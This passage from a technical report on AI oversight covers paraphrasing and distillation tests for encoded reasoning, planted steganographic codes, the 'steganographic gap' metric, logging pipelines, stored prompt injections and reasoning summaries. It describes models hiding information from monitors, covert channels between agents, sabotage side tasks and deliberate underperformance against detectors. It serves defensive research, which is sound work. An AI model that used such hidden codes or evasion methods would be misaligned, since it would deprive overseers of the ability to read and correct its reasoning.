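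A monitor should therefore read both the original and the paraphrase wherever a barrier is running. It can look for odd wording in the original and use the paraphrase to check what the model will act on. Large differences between the two would suggest that the paraphraser made a mistake or could not interpret the passage. Reading both roughly doubles the monitor's work, but a classifier that uses little compute could scan the originals and send only strange passages to the full monitor. Without a barrier, the model continues from its own words, so the monitor should always have the original and needs a paraphrase only as an aid. A summary written for users cannot replace either version.

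### Training with a paraphraser or adding one later

Schulz describes two places to use the paraphraser. One is during reinforcement learning, where it rewrites the model's reasoning. If the model drifts into a private language, the paraphraser loses part of the content, so the model solves fewer problems and earns less reward. Training then favours reasoning that the paraphraser can read, which a reward for correct answers alone does not do.

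The same training also rewards any code that survives the paraphraser. Schulz cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models trained against a paraphraser still learned to pass hidden information to each other. Adaptation may not require training. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing disrupted an established covert channel between AI agents. But when a paraphraser rewrote the agents' messages from the start, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate.

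The other option is to train without a paraphraser and add one in deployment. The model then can't learn to evade the paraphraser during training, and if performance stays the same, the model was probably not relying on hidden wording. However, nothing keeps the reasoning readable during training, and the model is not used to continuing from paraphrased text. Hristov measured a drop from 68 successes to 59, which may be partly due to this unfamiliarity.

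Schulz suggests that if training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible. A code that depends on wording might survive the first paraphraser but not the second. Switching paraphrasers would not help much with information encoded in the choice of examples or the pattern of the argument, because any faithful paraphraser tends to preserve those.

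Developers can also reward readable reasoning directly. DeepSeek did this to stop a model from mixing languages, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models for monitorability itself. Schulz warns that penalizing whatever a monitor finds suspicious can teach a model to hide it in innocuous-looking text, so developers have to choose the reward carefully.

Whether to train with a paraphraser depends partly on which problem is more pressing, illegible reasoning or steganographic reasoning. Illegible reasoning already occurs in frontier models, and training with a paraphraser is a reasonable way to discourage it. Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, but the same training might encourage it, and it would be much harder to notice than illegible text. A developer who can monitor the original reasoning should therefore probably keep the paraphraser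 out of training and use it in deployment for high-risk tasks, where some loss of performance is acceptable.

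## Using paraphrase to test whether reasoning hides information

Paraphrasing can also help a developer find out whether a model's reasoning contains hidden information. If the model stores useful information in its choice of words or layout, a paraphrase should lose some of it, and a model that learns from the paraphrase should solve fewer problems. If performance doesn't drop, the developer has some reason to trust a monitor that reads the reasoning.

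That trust can matter a lot. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an exercise in which the model had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. It succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning and 46 percent when it could reason in private.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

The simplest test is to run the paraphrase barrier and see whether the model's scores fall, though they may fall only because the interruptions distract the model. Roger, who had proposed the barrier with Greenblatt, ran into this problem in exploratory work on a Claude model. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7 percent.

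In 2025, Roger ran a less direct test at Anthropic, using a method that Anwar and colleagues call paraphrase-and-distill. Distillation means training one model to imitate text that another has written. Roger collected 10,000 passages of reasoning in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved math problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, following rules meant to standardize the style. Roger then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, one on the original passages and the other on the paraphrases. Both copies then solved new problems without a paraphraser.

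If the originals contained a code, such as a meaningful choice between numbered and bulleted lists, the first copy could learn it, but learning it should be much harder for the second.

On 1,500 samples from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the two copies scored within about 1.5 points of each other. Roger also paraphrased each passage in several separate pieces, which made the style less consistent and lowered the score slightly. That comparison is less exact because he skipped a filter used in the main experiment, which discarded any paraphrase more than 25 percent longer or shorter than its original. Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but training them on paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

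Another variant deleted words at random before training. Deleting 5 percent of the words lowered the score a little, and deleting 20 percent lowered it a lot. If the originals had contained a fragile code, the deletions should have hurt them more than they hurt the paraphrases, but Roger found no significant difference. He considered this result ambiguous, since base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text of any kind.

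One further copy learned to answer with no reasoning, and another learned to answer after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both did badly, so the benefit of reasoning came from what the text contained and not just from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

### A rough upper bound

A code could exist even if the gap between the two copies is small, because the paraphraser may have left most of it intact. Roger judged from reading the paraphrases that they had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and answers. If losing a fifth of a code lowers the score by about 1.4 points, losing all of it should lower the score by at most five times as much, or 7 points. Reasoning as a whole raised the score by more than 50 points, so hidden reasoning could account for only a small part of the benefit. Roger said a gap of 5 points in a later model would worry him a great deal. By the same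 arithmetic, a code could then account for as much as 25 points.

The bound is looser than it looks. If both copies were right about 90 percent of the time, chance could move the difference between them by about 2 points either way, so the true gap might be 3.5 points and the bound about 17. The calculation also assumes that a code loses value in proportion to how much of it the paraphraser destroys, but a code that repeats each piece of information several times could lose a fifth of its text without losing any information. Roger also pointed out that a few lines of visible reasoning might provide most of the 50 points. A model could then do a lot of hidden reasoning that hardly affected its score.

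The paraphrases were not entirely faithful either. In one example, Claude correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then wrote that it wanted to double-check. The paraphraser changed this to say that the result was wrong. The copy trained on paraphrases still did nearly as well, so such errors were either uncommon or fairly harmless in mathematics.

### Anthropic's later tests

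Anthropic repeated the procedure for Opus 4.6 with 11,000 mathematics transcripts. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the paraphrases under instructions that reduced how often it copied long passages from the original. The two trained copies did about equally well on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information that Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on mathematics tasks.

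The AIME had only 30 questions that year, and each copy answered every question 16 times. With 480 answers per copy and accuracy of around 90 percent, random variation could hide a gap of about 4 points. Multiplying by five, as Roger did, gives a bound of about 20 points, which is less reassuring than "very similar" suggests. The reasoning also came from a version of the model saved before training ended. This is probably a minor weakness, because Anthropic expects that a code would develop gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already over.

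The result is part of Anthropic's wider safety argument. In a risk report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning fully explains how the model reached its answer. It makes the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 cannot think at length, step by step, about something it leaves out of its readable reasoning. A hidden code would break both this argument and the safety case that Schulz outlined.

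Anthropic expects the result to carry over to other subjects because mathematics is among the tasks that should benefit most from step-by-step reasoning. This is reasonable if models develop codes to think more efficiently, but less convincing if they do so to avoid a penalty, since a model has little reason to conceal how it solved an equation. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish the content of reasoning during training, which should reduce the risk that models develop codes to avoid a penalty. However, an error let the reward depend on that content in fewer than 0.01 percent of the training episodes for Opus 4.6.

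The risk report also describes the experiment as more direct than it was. Both mathematics scores came from newly trained copies of the base model, so they show how much a copy can learn from paraphrased reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about how Opus 4.6 uses its own reasoning, but the report says that Opus 4.6 solved the problems as well as before when a paraphrase replaced its thinking text.

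The test also can't detect computation that leaves no trace in the text. Roger had found no benefit from counting before answering, but Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 performs slightly better with meaningless filler, such as a sequence of numbers. The model seems to use the extra tokens to do some computation in parallel. Anthropic considers this much less dangerous than encoded reasoning, because the model can't use it to build one step on another.

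Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April, repeats the test with 9,000 transcripts and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again finds similar scores. It adds that even if the model isn't using a code, it may not write down everything a monitor needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists no such test in its contents. Anthropic had called the test resource-intensive, and Opus 5 was not its most capable model, which may explain the omission.

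### Six planted codes

Paraphrase-and-distill works only if the paraphraser removes hidden information and keeps everything else. Anwar and colleagues tested this by planting codes themselves. In their artificial lending task, a model summarized a loan application and then, in a separate run, accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. The correct decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The financial details alone predicted the correct decision about 70 percent of the time.

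The researchers trained the model to signal the applicant's nationality in the summaries without stating it, and to use the signal when making the decision. The model used one of six codes, of which two relied on layout, two on wording and two on meaning. With the original summaries, the model was right every time.

Two paraphrasers, the same model with different instructions, then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each code. The mild paraphraser used Roger's instructions, adapted for non-mathematical text, and had to keep every detail. The aggressive one had to disrupt any possible code in the layout, wording or sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the model still made the correct decision from the paraphrase. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

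| How the summary signalled nationality | Type of code | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | Layout | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered lists or lists with dashes | Layout | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo with invented risk categories | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95% |
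| Favourable or unfavourable view of education and occupation | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the code based on active and passive sentences. The code in the capitalization of headings remained exactly as informative as before, although a simple program could have removed it by converting every heading to lower case. It would therefore be useful to apply rules like those described for character normalization before paraphrasing.

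The codes based on meaning survived both paraphrasers, as expected. A monitor that compared many summaries could still detect that similar degrees counted for some applicants and against others, but it would be much less likely to detect this from one summary.

The 38 percent figure for "employment" and "job" is well below chance, so the aggressive paraphraser cannot simply have erased that code. It probably often swapped the two words, which misled a model that still relied on them. If there were equal numbers of English and Welsh applicants, reversing the model's decisions would have given the right answer 62 percent of the time. This matters for paraphrase-and-distill because the second copy learns from the paraphrased text and could learn the reversed code. Anwar and colleagues did not retrain their model on the paraphrases, so the drops in the table may overstate how much information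 the paraphrasers destroyed.

### What the aggressive paraphraser damaged

Aggressive paraphrasing also changed facts. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 100 summaries per code with their paraphrases and judge whether the content was the same. They also trained a model on summaries without a code and tested it on 2,000 more such summaries before and after paraphrasing. With no code present, any change in the model's decisions had to come from changes to the content or style.

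| | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content preserved | – | 97% | 84% |
| Correct when the loan should be accepted | 71% | 69% | 74% |
| Correct when the loan should be rejected | 67% | 66% | 59% |
| Correct overall | 69% | 67% | 66% |

Overall accuracy fell by only three points, but the errors shifted towards accepting loans. The aggressive paraphraser tended to replace exact figures with vague ones, such as "more than $11,000" for $11,457, or omit them. High spending is a reason to reject an application, so a vaguer summary makes the applicant look safer. In one case the paraphraser described annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, a twelvefold error.

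A developer who checked only the overall score could easily miss this. The same could happen in a safety pipeline if a paraphraser softened warnings in a model's reasoning. A monitor might then make about as many mistakes as before but let more of the dangerous cases through.

### Two readings of each result

If a developer runs paraphrase-and-distill and the two copies score about the same, the reasoning may have contained no code. But the paraphraser may also have preserved a code, as the mild one did with the headings, so that both copies learned it. Or the original model may have relied on a code that neither copy learned because a few thousand examples were too few.

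If the copy trained on paraphrases scores lower, the paraphraser may have removed a useful code, or it may have damaged the ordinary reasoning, for instance by turning annual figures into monthly ones. The paraphrases may also be in a style that is harder for the base model to learn. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the test is a poor way to look for encoded reasoning, because either result has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

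Equal scores can still be evidence against a code without ruling one out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model uses a code, and that the test would reveal such a code half the time. If the two copies then score the same, the chance falls to about 5 percent. This is much weaker evidence than the heading "Ruling out encoded content" in Anthropic's system cards implies. The test would almost never reveal a code based on meaning, so for that kind of code the developer's estimate should stay at about 10 percent.

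The experiment also covered only the paraphrasing step. Anwar and colleagues did not train fresh copies on the two sets of summaries, so they showed that the test relies on an unsafe assumption without measuring how often the whole test goes wrong. Their mild paraphraser was a much smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's revised instructions for Opus 4.6 made the paraphrases less repetitive. Nobody has published a check of Anthropic's paraphraser against known codes, so its success rate could be much better than the one in the table.

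Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that planted codes may be unusually hard to disrupt. They trained the model on clear examples, each with one consistent signal, whereas reinforcement learning might produce a noisier code that is easier to disrupt, or several codes at once. Loan summaries also leave more room than mathematics for hiding information in meaning, though the choice of which method to try first on a math problem can also carry a message.

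### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues compare how useful the same text is to two models, instead of relying on a paraphraser to remove a code. The Receiver may have the code, while the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have it. If the text helps the Receiver more, it may contain information that only the Receiver can decode.

Let *Z* be the reasoning and U a measure of success on some task, such as accuracy. The usable information in *Z* is the improvement that a reader gets from it:

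I_rec = U_rec(with *Z*) − U_rec(without *Z*)

I_sen = U_sen(with *Z*) − U_sen(without *Z*)

This is the generalized V-information mentioned earlier. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Suppose the Receiver solves 40 of 100 problems without the reasoning and 90 with it, while the Sentinel solves 35 without it and 55 with it. The reasoning adds 50 points to the Receiver's score and 20 to the Sentinel's, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's 50-point gain gives a normalized gap of 0.6, which means 60 percent of that gain was available only to the Receiver. Subtracting each model's score without the reasoning accounts for the fact that the Receiver may simply be better at the task.

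The gap measures how much the hidden content helps, whereas the 2023 tests of the paraphrase barrier measured how many hidden bits got through. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles a yes-or-no decision, and a long hidden message produces no gap if it is unrelated to the task.

### Gaps for the six codes

For the loan summaries, the Sentinel was a model trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It was right on 68.2 percent of new ones, close to the 70 percent that the financial details allow. The table gives the gap for each code in percentage points.

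| Code | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Lists | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive sentences | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral or sceptical summary | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable view | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The original summaries produced gaps of 27 to 52 points, so the method detected all six codes, including the two based on meaning. One would expect a gap of about 30 points, because the Receiver always knew the right answer and the Sentinel had to rely on the finances. In the two cases with much larger gaps, the Sentinel did no better than guessing.

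With the headings, the gap came mostly from the style of the summaries rather than the code. The coded summaries were long and cautious, but the Sentinel had learned from short lists, and the unfamiliar style led it to accept almost everyone. When the researchers had the Sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8 to 65.2 percent, which would cut the gap to about 35 points. Rewriting did not help with the sceptical memos, which contained invented problems that misled the Sentinel and that the Receiver had learned to treat as a signal.

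The inflated gap for headings suggests that an unfamiliar style could produce a gap even where there is no code. The experiment did not measure how often this happens, because all six sets of summaries contained a code. Another experiment, in which models tracked a series of coin flips, included a test without code words, but it offers only some reassurance. The same model, trained without code words, served as both Receiver and Sentinel in that test, so the two shared a style and the test could not have revealed a gap caused by style. The normalized gap was 0.01, compared with 0.92 when the Receiver used four code words for heads and tails that the Sentinel had not learned.

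The negative gaps mean that the Receiver did worse than the Sentinel after paraphrasing. An optimal Receiver would ignore a misleading signal, but this one kept relying on words that the paraphraser had changed. A developer using the gap to check a paraphraser would therefore need to retrain the Receiver on the paraphrased text before concluding that the code was gone.

### A paraphraser that reveals the code

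A paraphraser can close the gap either by destroying information that the Receiver uses or by making that information readable to the Sentinel. The second is much better for oversight, because the monitor can read the model's reasoning and the model can still do its task.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to do this on the coin-flip reasoning, in which "Sun" or "East" stood for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reinforcement learning rewarded the paraphraser for reducing the gap and penalized it if the Receiver's answer changed. This almost eliminated the gap. The paraphrases were much more useful to the Sentinel than the originals and just as useful to the Receiver. A second paraphraser, trained the same way but without the reward for reducing the gap, did not make the text much more useful to the Sentinel.

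Making the Sentinel reason about the text for longer before answering also helped, in a test with a simpler code that used only "Sun" and "Moon". It worked out the meaning of the code words more often, and the gap shrank. This method needs no trained paraphraser, but a code with one word for each outcome is very easy to break.

A paraphraser could earn the reward without translating anything, by working out the result of the coin flips itself and stating it plainly for the Sentinel. On harder tasks, it might also learn to write whatever leads the Sentinel to the Receiver's answer. Anyone using such a paraphraser in a monitor would therefore need to compare its output with the original reasoning, as they would with a model that translates illegible reasoning into plain language.

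### Choosing the Sentinel and the task

The size of the gap depends on the Sentinel. A Sentinel that is too weak can miss openly stated information, which makes uncoded reasoning look coded. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several, because a gap that persists with very capable Sentinels is stronger evidence of a code. A weak Sentinel can also produce the opposite error. When the reasoning was in plain text, a small Sentinel benefited from it more than the Receiver did because it had more room to improve, so the gap was negative.

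Two of the loan experiments show how much this choice can matter. One, separate from the six codes, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones without mentioning nationality. The correct decision was to accept the Welsh applicants and reject the English ones. An untrained copy of the model served as the Sentinel and predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model did, at 88 percent. There was no positive gap, and Anwar and colleagues classed the code as public.

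The last of the six planted codes also described one group favourably and the other unfavourably, but produced a gap of 28 points. This may be because its Sentinel had learned to judge applicants by their finances, while the untrained copy followed the tone. If so, a different Sentinel might have found little or no hidden information in the same summaries.

A good Sentinel will be especially hard to find for the most capable models. It has to match the Receiver's ability without knowing the code, and a company's strongest model may have no equal outside its own family. But related models may share habits of language. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher, and other GPT-4.1 models got more out of the text than GPT-5 models did. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 began its training with reasoning written largely by Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 might understand a code that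 Opus 4.6 had inherited. If so, a test with Opus 4.5 as the Sentinel could miss the hidden information.

The gap depends just as much on the task. Anwar and colleagues applied ROT13, which changes letters but not digits, to reasoning about mathematics and other subjects. Sentinels could still predict the answers from the digits, so the gap was close to zero. The researchers then changed the task to finding remarks that showed the model knew someone was testing it. Those remarks were in words, and the gap grew sharply as more of the text was in ROT13.

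An overseer therefore has to decide in advance what a model might be hiding. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of tasks based on specific threats, such as recovering the secret trigger for a flaw a model has inserted into a program. The gap can still miss information that the model will use only later. It can also miss a code if the Receiver does badly on purpose, although the researchers think a model would have trouble doing this convincingly against several Sentinels at once.

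Paraphrase-and-distill uses a fixed task, which was solving mathematics problems in Anthropic's tests. It needs no separate Sentinel, so it is easier to run on a company's strongest model. Both methods would be more informative if developers first tried them on reasoning that contains a known code. For example, developers could plant a code in some of the 11,000 transcripts to see whether the copies learn it and whether the paraphraser removes it. They could also use a matching set with an unusual style but no code to measure how often either method raises a false alarm.

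## Keeping the raw record and testing the whole pipeline

The round-trip check, the comparison of two copies and the monitor behind a paraphrase barrier all depend on the original text or tokens, so a pipeline should save the originals before any step changes them.

### The order of the stages

A workable order has five steps:

1. Store the input exactly as it arrived, with the time and the source, such as a user's message or a web page. If the caller submitted token numbers, store those.
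2. Compute cheap features from the raw text, such as the number of invisible characters, the number of words that mix scripts, the average characters per token and the result of the round-trip check.
3. Make the transformed copy.
4. Run each detector on the version it reads best, and give at least one detector both the copy and the raw features.
5. Log the results, what the transformation changed, and which version of the transformation ran.

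When making the copy, the pipeline can apply NFKC and delete invisible characters before decoding anything, since this may repair an encoded string that someone has split. Look-alike replacement and case folding must wait until after decoding because they can garble Base64. The pipeline must then apply the same character rules to the decoded text as to the rest of the message.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that involve analysing a model's reasoning, and found that word-frequency statistics and probes often did better on unfamiliar data than a language model prompted to act as a monitor. Word frequencies take very little compute, but paraphrasing the text changes them.

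The version number matters because the same raw text can produce a different copy next month. With a rule-based normalizer, the team can recreate any old copy from the raw text and the version number, so it does not have to store one. Nobody can reliably recreate a paraphrase this way, especially if the company that hosts the model updates it without notice, so the pipeline has to store the paraphrase itself.

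The log should also record how much text each detector received. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes a tool that condenses the record of an AI agent's work. An early version kept only the last 40 of about 61 facts without warning, and the programs that relied on it failed every test of one kind. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), which tests monitors on saved runs of AI agents, includes an audit confirming that no monitor's input had been cut short. A production system could make the same check on every message by comparing the length of the original text with the length the detector received.

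### One log entry

The table shows a complete entry for the message to the office librarian, with invented names and numbers. The code U+200B stands for the zero-width space.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Message and time | 4182, 5 December 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Source | Public contact form |
| Raw text | "The lib[U+200B]rary opens at nine on Sunday", 36 characters, 38 bytes |
| Keyed hash of raw text | 9f3ac17e (first eight digits) |
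| Raw features | 1 invisible character, inside a Latin word; 0 words mixing scripts |
| Transformation | Office normalizer 2.3, Unicode 17.0 data |
| Changes | Character 8 deleted; 2 capitals made lower case; nothing decoded |
| Transformed copy | "the library opens at nine on sunday", 35 characters, 35 bytes |
| Keyword filter 1.8 | Raw text: no match. Copy: "library" |
| Attack classifier 5.1 | Copy and raw features: 0.04, threshold 0.80 |
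| Evidence | "lib[U+200B]rary" |
| Note | The keyword matched only after a deletion. No other sign of an attack. |
| Action | Raw text forwarded to the librarian, no alarm |
| Deletion dates | All message text: 4 January 2027. Other fields: 5 June 2027 |

The evidence field holds an exact quotation because a paraphrase ("the word library was altered") would not let a reviewer check the claim. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar format for a tool that lets a model report its own misbehaviour. The model has to quote the relevant passage verbatim and add a summary of one to three sentences, so that a monitor can understand the quotation without more context.

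A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the code. The office can use it to check that nobody has altered the stored message, and to recognize the same message if it arrives again after the text is gone. The hash should depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone who obtained the log could compute hashes of likely messages and look for a match.

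### Storage, personal data and access

Storage is rarely the main problem. If a service handles a million exchanges a day at 4 kilobytes each, a month of raw text takes up 120 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. An agent's reasoning and tool results might take 100 kilobytes per exchange, or 3 terabytes a month, which is still manageable for a business of that size.

Personal data is a much bigger problem, since people write to assistants about their illnesses and debts and sometimes paste in passwords. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary for that purpose. A company can argue that it needs to keep raw text for some period to detect attacks. It will have more trouble defending a decision to keep every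 conversation in case someone finds a use for it.

Retention periods can differ by the kind of record. A service might keep all raw text for 30 days, confirmed attacks and a small random sample for a year, and features and version numbers without any text for a period in between. The random sample is needed to estimate how often harmless messages contain a feature. Features aren't automatically anonymous, though, since someone could make a fair guess at a user's language from a count of Persian joiners attached to the account.

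Redacting names and numbers before storage can also remove evidence, because redaction is another transformation. The service could give most staff a redacted copy, keep the original in a separate store that only a few named people can open, and log each time they do. Most reviews will not need the original. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents that study the failures of other agents. They start from short reports and can open the original traces when they need to verify a claim.

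Some companies will also have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime (*EU AI Act Article 12 delay*, 2026). An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed this duty for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, Mondaq gives the start date as 2 August 2028.

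A company that screens job applicants with a language model will have to log what that system does because such screening is high-risk under the Act, though a prompt filter isn't high-risk merely because it reads prompts. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems' logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and doesn't generally require a copy of every prompt, so a company could probably comply with entries like the one above after deleting the message text. The GDPR already applies to companies that are still waiting for the Act's logging requirement to take effect.

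### Stored attacks that still work

A planted instruction is still dangerous after it has been logged. If an analyst asks a language model to summarize last week's alarms, the model reads every attack that raised one and may follow an instruction planted there. Older tools have a similar weakness. A web page that displays the log may run a script contained in a message, and line breaks can make part of a message look like a separate log entry.

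The raw store should keep the exact bytes, but anything that displays them should show control characters, invisible characters and markup as visible codes, as the sample entry does with U+200B. *Hacking or Just Failing?* describes protecting models that read such records by fencing off text written by the monitored agent and labeling it as untrusted. A model can still ignore the fence, so a model that reads logs should also be unable to send messages, open links or change files. Nobody should connect the raw store to the company's search index or add it to a training set without screening, since either would expose new models to old attacks.

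### Reasoning summaries

Developers often give their customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. For monitoring, the summary is a paraphrase that omits most of the original text.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* invited customers who needed the full text, "in rare cases", to ask for it. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but many recent models return no reasoning text unless the customer requests it. Anthropic still sends customers the full reasoning, but only in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back on the next turn.

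The documentation gives "preventing misuse" as the reason. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that competitors use reasoning to train their own models without permission, which can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Reasoning can also contain private information, and on several newer models the encrypted text works only for the account that created it or accounts linked to it.

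OpenAI gave a different mix of reasons in September 2024. In a statement quoted in the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), it called a hidden chain of thought "a unique opportunity for monitoring models". OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company cannot train the reasoning to follow its policies. It did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Google's programming interface likewise returns encrypted reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), though its developer console displays the thinking process.

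These are respectable reasons for withholding reasoning from the public, but withholding it leaves only the developer able to monitor the original. OpenAI's monitors generally read everything the model produces, according to *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, who also found that monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers. A bank that builds an assistant on a model whose developer withholds the reasoning can't run a monitor that reads it. If the bank needs one, it can use an open-weight model, whose reasoning is visible to whoever runs it.

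There is still little good evidence on how much a monitor loses by reading a summary instead of the full trace. Guan and colleagues left the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models out of their comparison because their interfaces provide only summaries. The closest measurement comes from Algaba and colleagues, who tested how well a reader could predict whether a model's answer was correct, which is a different task from detecting misbehaviour. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) write in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that, in this study, how much summaries and full traces helped depended heavily on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the prompt.

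Other results suggest caution about relying on summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that displayed summaries contained only about a fifth as much text as the hidden reasoning, and that one covered only the formatting of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor reading only the final answer would miss 55.4 percent of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. A summary preserves more evidence than the answer but may preserve much less than the reasoning, because its writer aims to keep the key ideas and the evidence may be one odd sentence.

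Summaries can also make people overconfident. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people work on logic problems with a model's help. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning did no better than those who saw only its answer, but they trusted the model more.

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports, however, that current monitors often do better with less information. Summaries also make it possible to compare thousands of actions at once. *Hodoscope* (2026) reduces each action by an agent to two lines of about ten words, one for what it did and one for why, and leaves out details of the particular program so that similar actions get nearly identical descriptions. This is a sensible use of canonicalization to find unusual behaviour in a large collection, but someone then has to open the original to learn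 what happened. A customer who has only the provider's summary of a model's reasoning should label it as a summary when storing it, because a later investigator could easily mistake it for the reasoning itself.

### A test plan

The basic test runs the same saved items through the pipeline with each transformation switched on and off. *Hacking or Just Failing?* follows this design with three views of every run: the task and final report, the first view plus a complete log of actions, and the second view plus a list of computed changes. For a text pipeline, the views would be the raw text, the copy after each single step, the fully transformed copy, and the raw and transformed text together. The team should also record which kind of text each detector was trained on, because the test of AI-text detectors showed that a mismatch between training text and input text can badly hurt performance.

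Evaluators need to compare the results item by item, because equal totals can hide changes in which attacks a detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 700 of 1,000 attacks on raw text and 700 on normalized text. With normalization, it may have missed 80 attacks that it caught on raw text and caught 80 others that it had missed. In that case, running it on both versions would catch 780.

Notes attached to the text need testing too. Yeadon and colleagues had seven models look for errors in solutions to physics problems. When the models were told that a wrong final answer was correct, the share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer. A detector that reads "normalizer found no changes" above a message might likewise flag fewer problems. The team can test this by running the detector on the same message with an accurate note,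 a false note and no note.

Developers should build defences without seeing certain whole families of attacks, and keep those families for the test set, since Khan and P's frozen sanitizer did much worse on new families. Grouping also matters when estimating uncertainty. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each of 79 questions, and they resampled questions rather than solutions because solutions to one question tend to succeed or fail together. For the same reason, forty rewordings of one jailbreak should count as closer to one test item than to forty.

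Harmless text needs at least as much attention. The set should include Persian, Hindi, Thai, Russian, romanized Arabic, emoji, code, mathematical notation, encoded attachments, and questions from security professionals who quote attacks. Each group needs its own false alarm rate and enough messages to estimate it. Even if 200 Thai messages produce no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be 1.5 percent. For monitors of AI agents, METR's *MALT* (2025) provides labelled transcripts of misbehaviour along with confirmed benign runs.

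F1, a common score, can also mislead. It combines precision with the share of attacks caught, so it changes with the proportion of attacks in the test. A detector that correctly classifies 99 percent of attacks and 99 percent of harmless messages has an F1 of 0.99 when half the messages are attacks, but 0.66 when 1 percent are. Guan and colleagues instead multiply the share of attacks caught by the share of harmless messages passed, which gives 0.98 in both cases. Their score is better for comparing two versions of a pipeline, but a team running the detector still needs precision on realistic traffic to know how many false alarms its staff will have to read.

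A separate test checks that the meaning survives. A program can compare the numbers, units, names and negations in the original and the copy, and a person or a model can answer the same questions from each. The comparison has to run in both directions, because checking that every figure in the copy also appears in the original will catch invented figures but, as *Parsing the Stream* notes about its own checks, will not catch omissions or misreadings. The tool's developers also added a permanent test for every failure they fixed, a good habit for anyone maintaining a normalizer.

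Finally, authorized testers should attack the complete pipeline, knowing how it works and which version of the text each detector reads. They need a separate installation, an agreed scope and a secure place to store successful attacks. Their report should include how many hours they spent and how many attempts they made, because failing to get through in one afternoon is weak evidence that the pipeline is secure. Some testers should get no feedback from the live system and practise on a private copy, as a patient attacker would.

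### When the alarms fall

After a team installs a new normalizer, the number of alarms may drop. The pleasant explanations are that there are fewer attacks or that the new version causes fewer false alarms. The unpleasant one is that it deletes something a detector was using. Several symptoms point to lost evidence:

- The drop begins on the day of the installation, not gradually.
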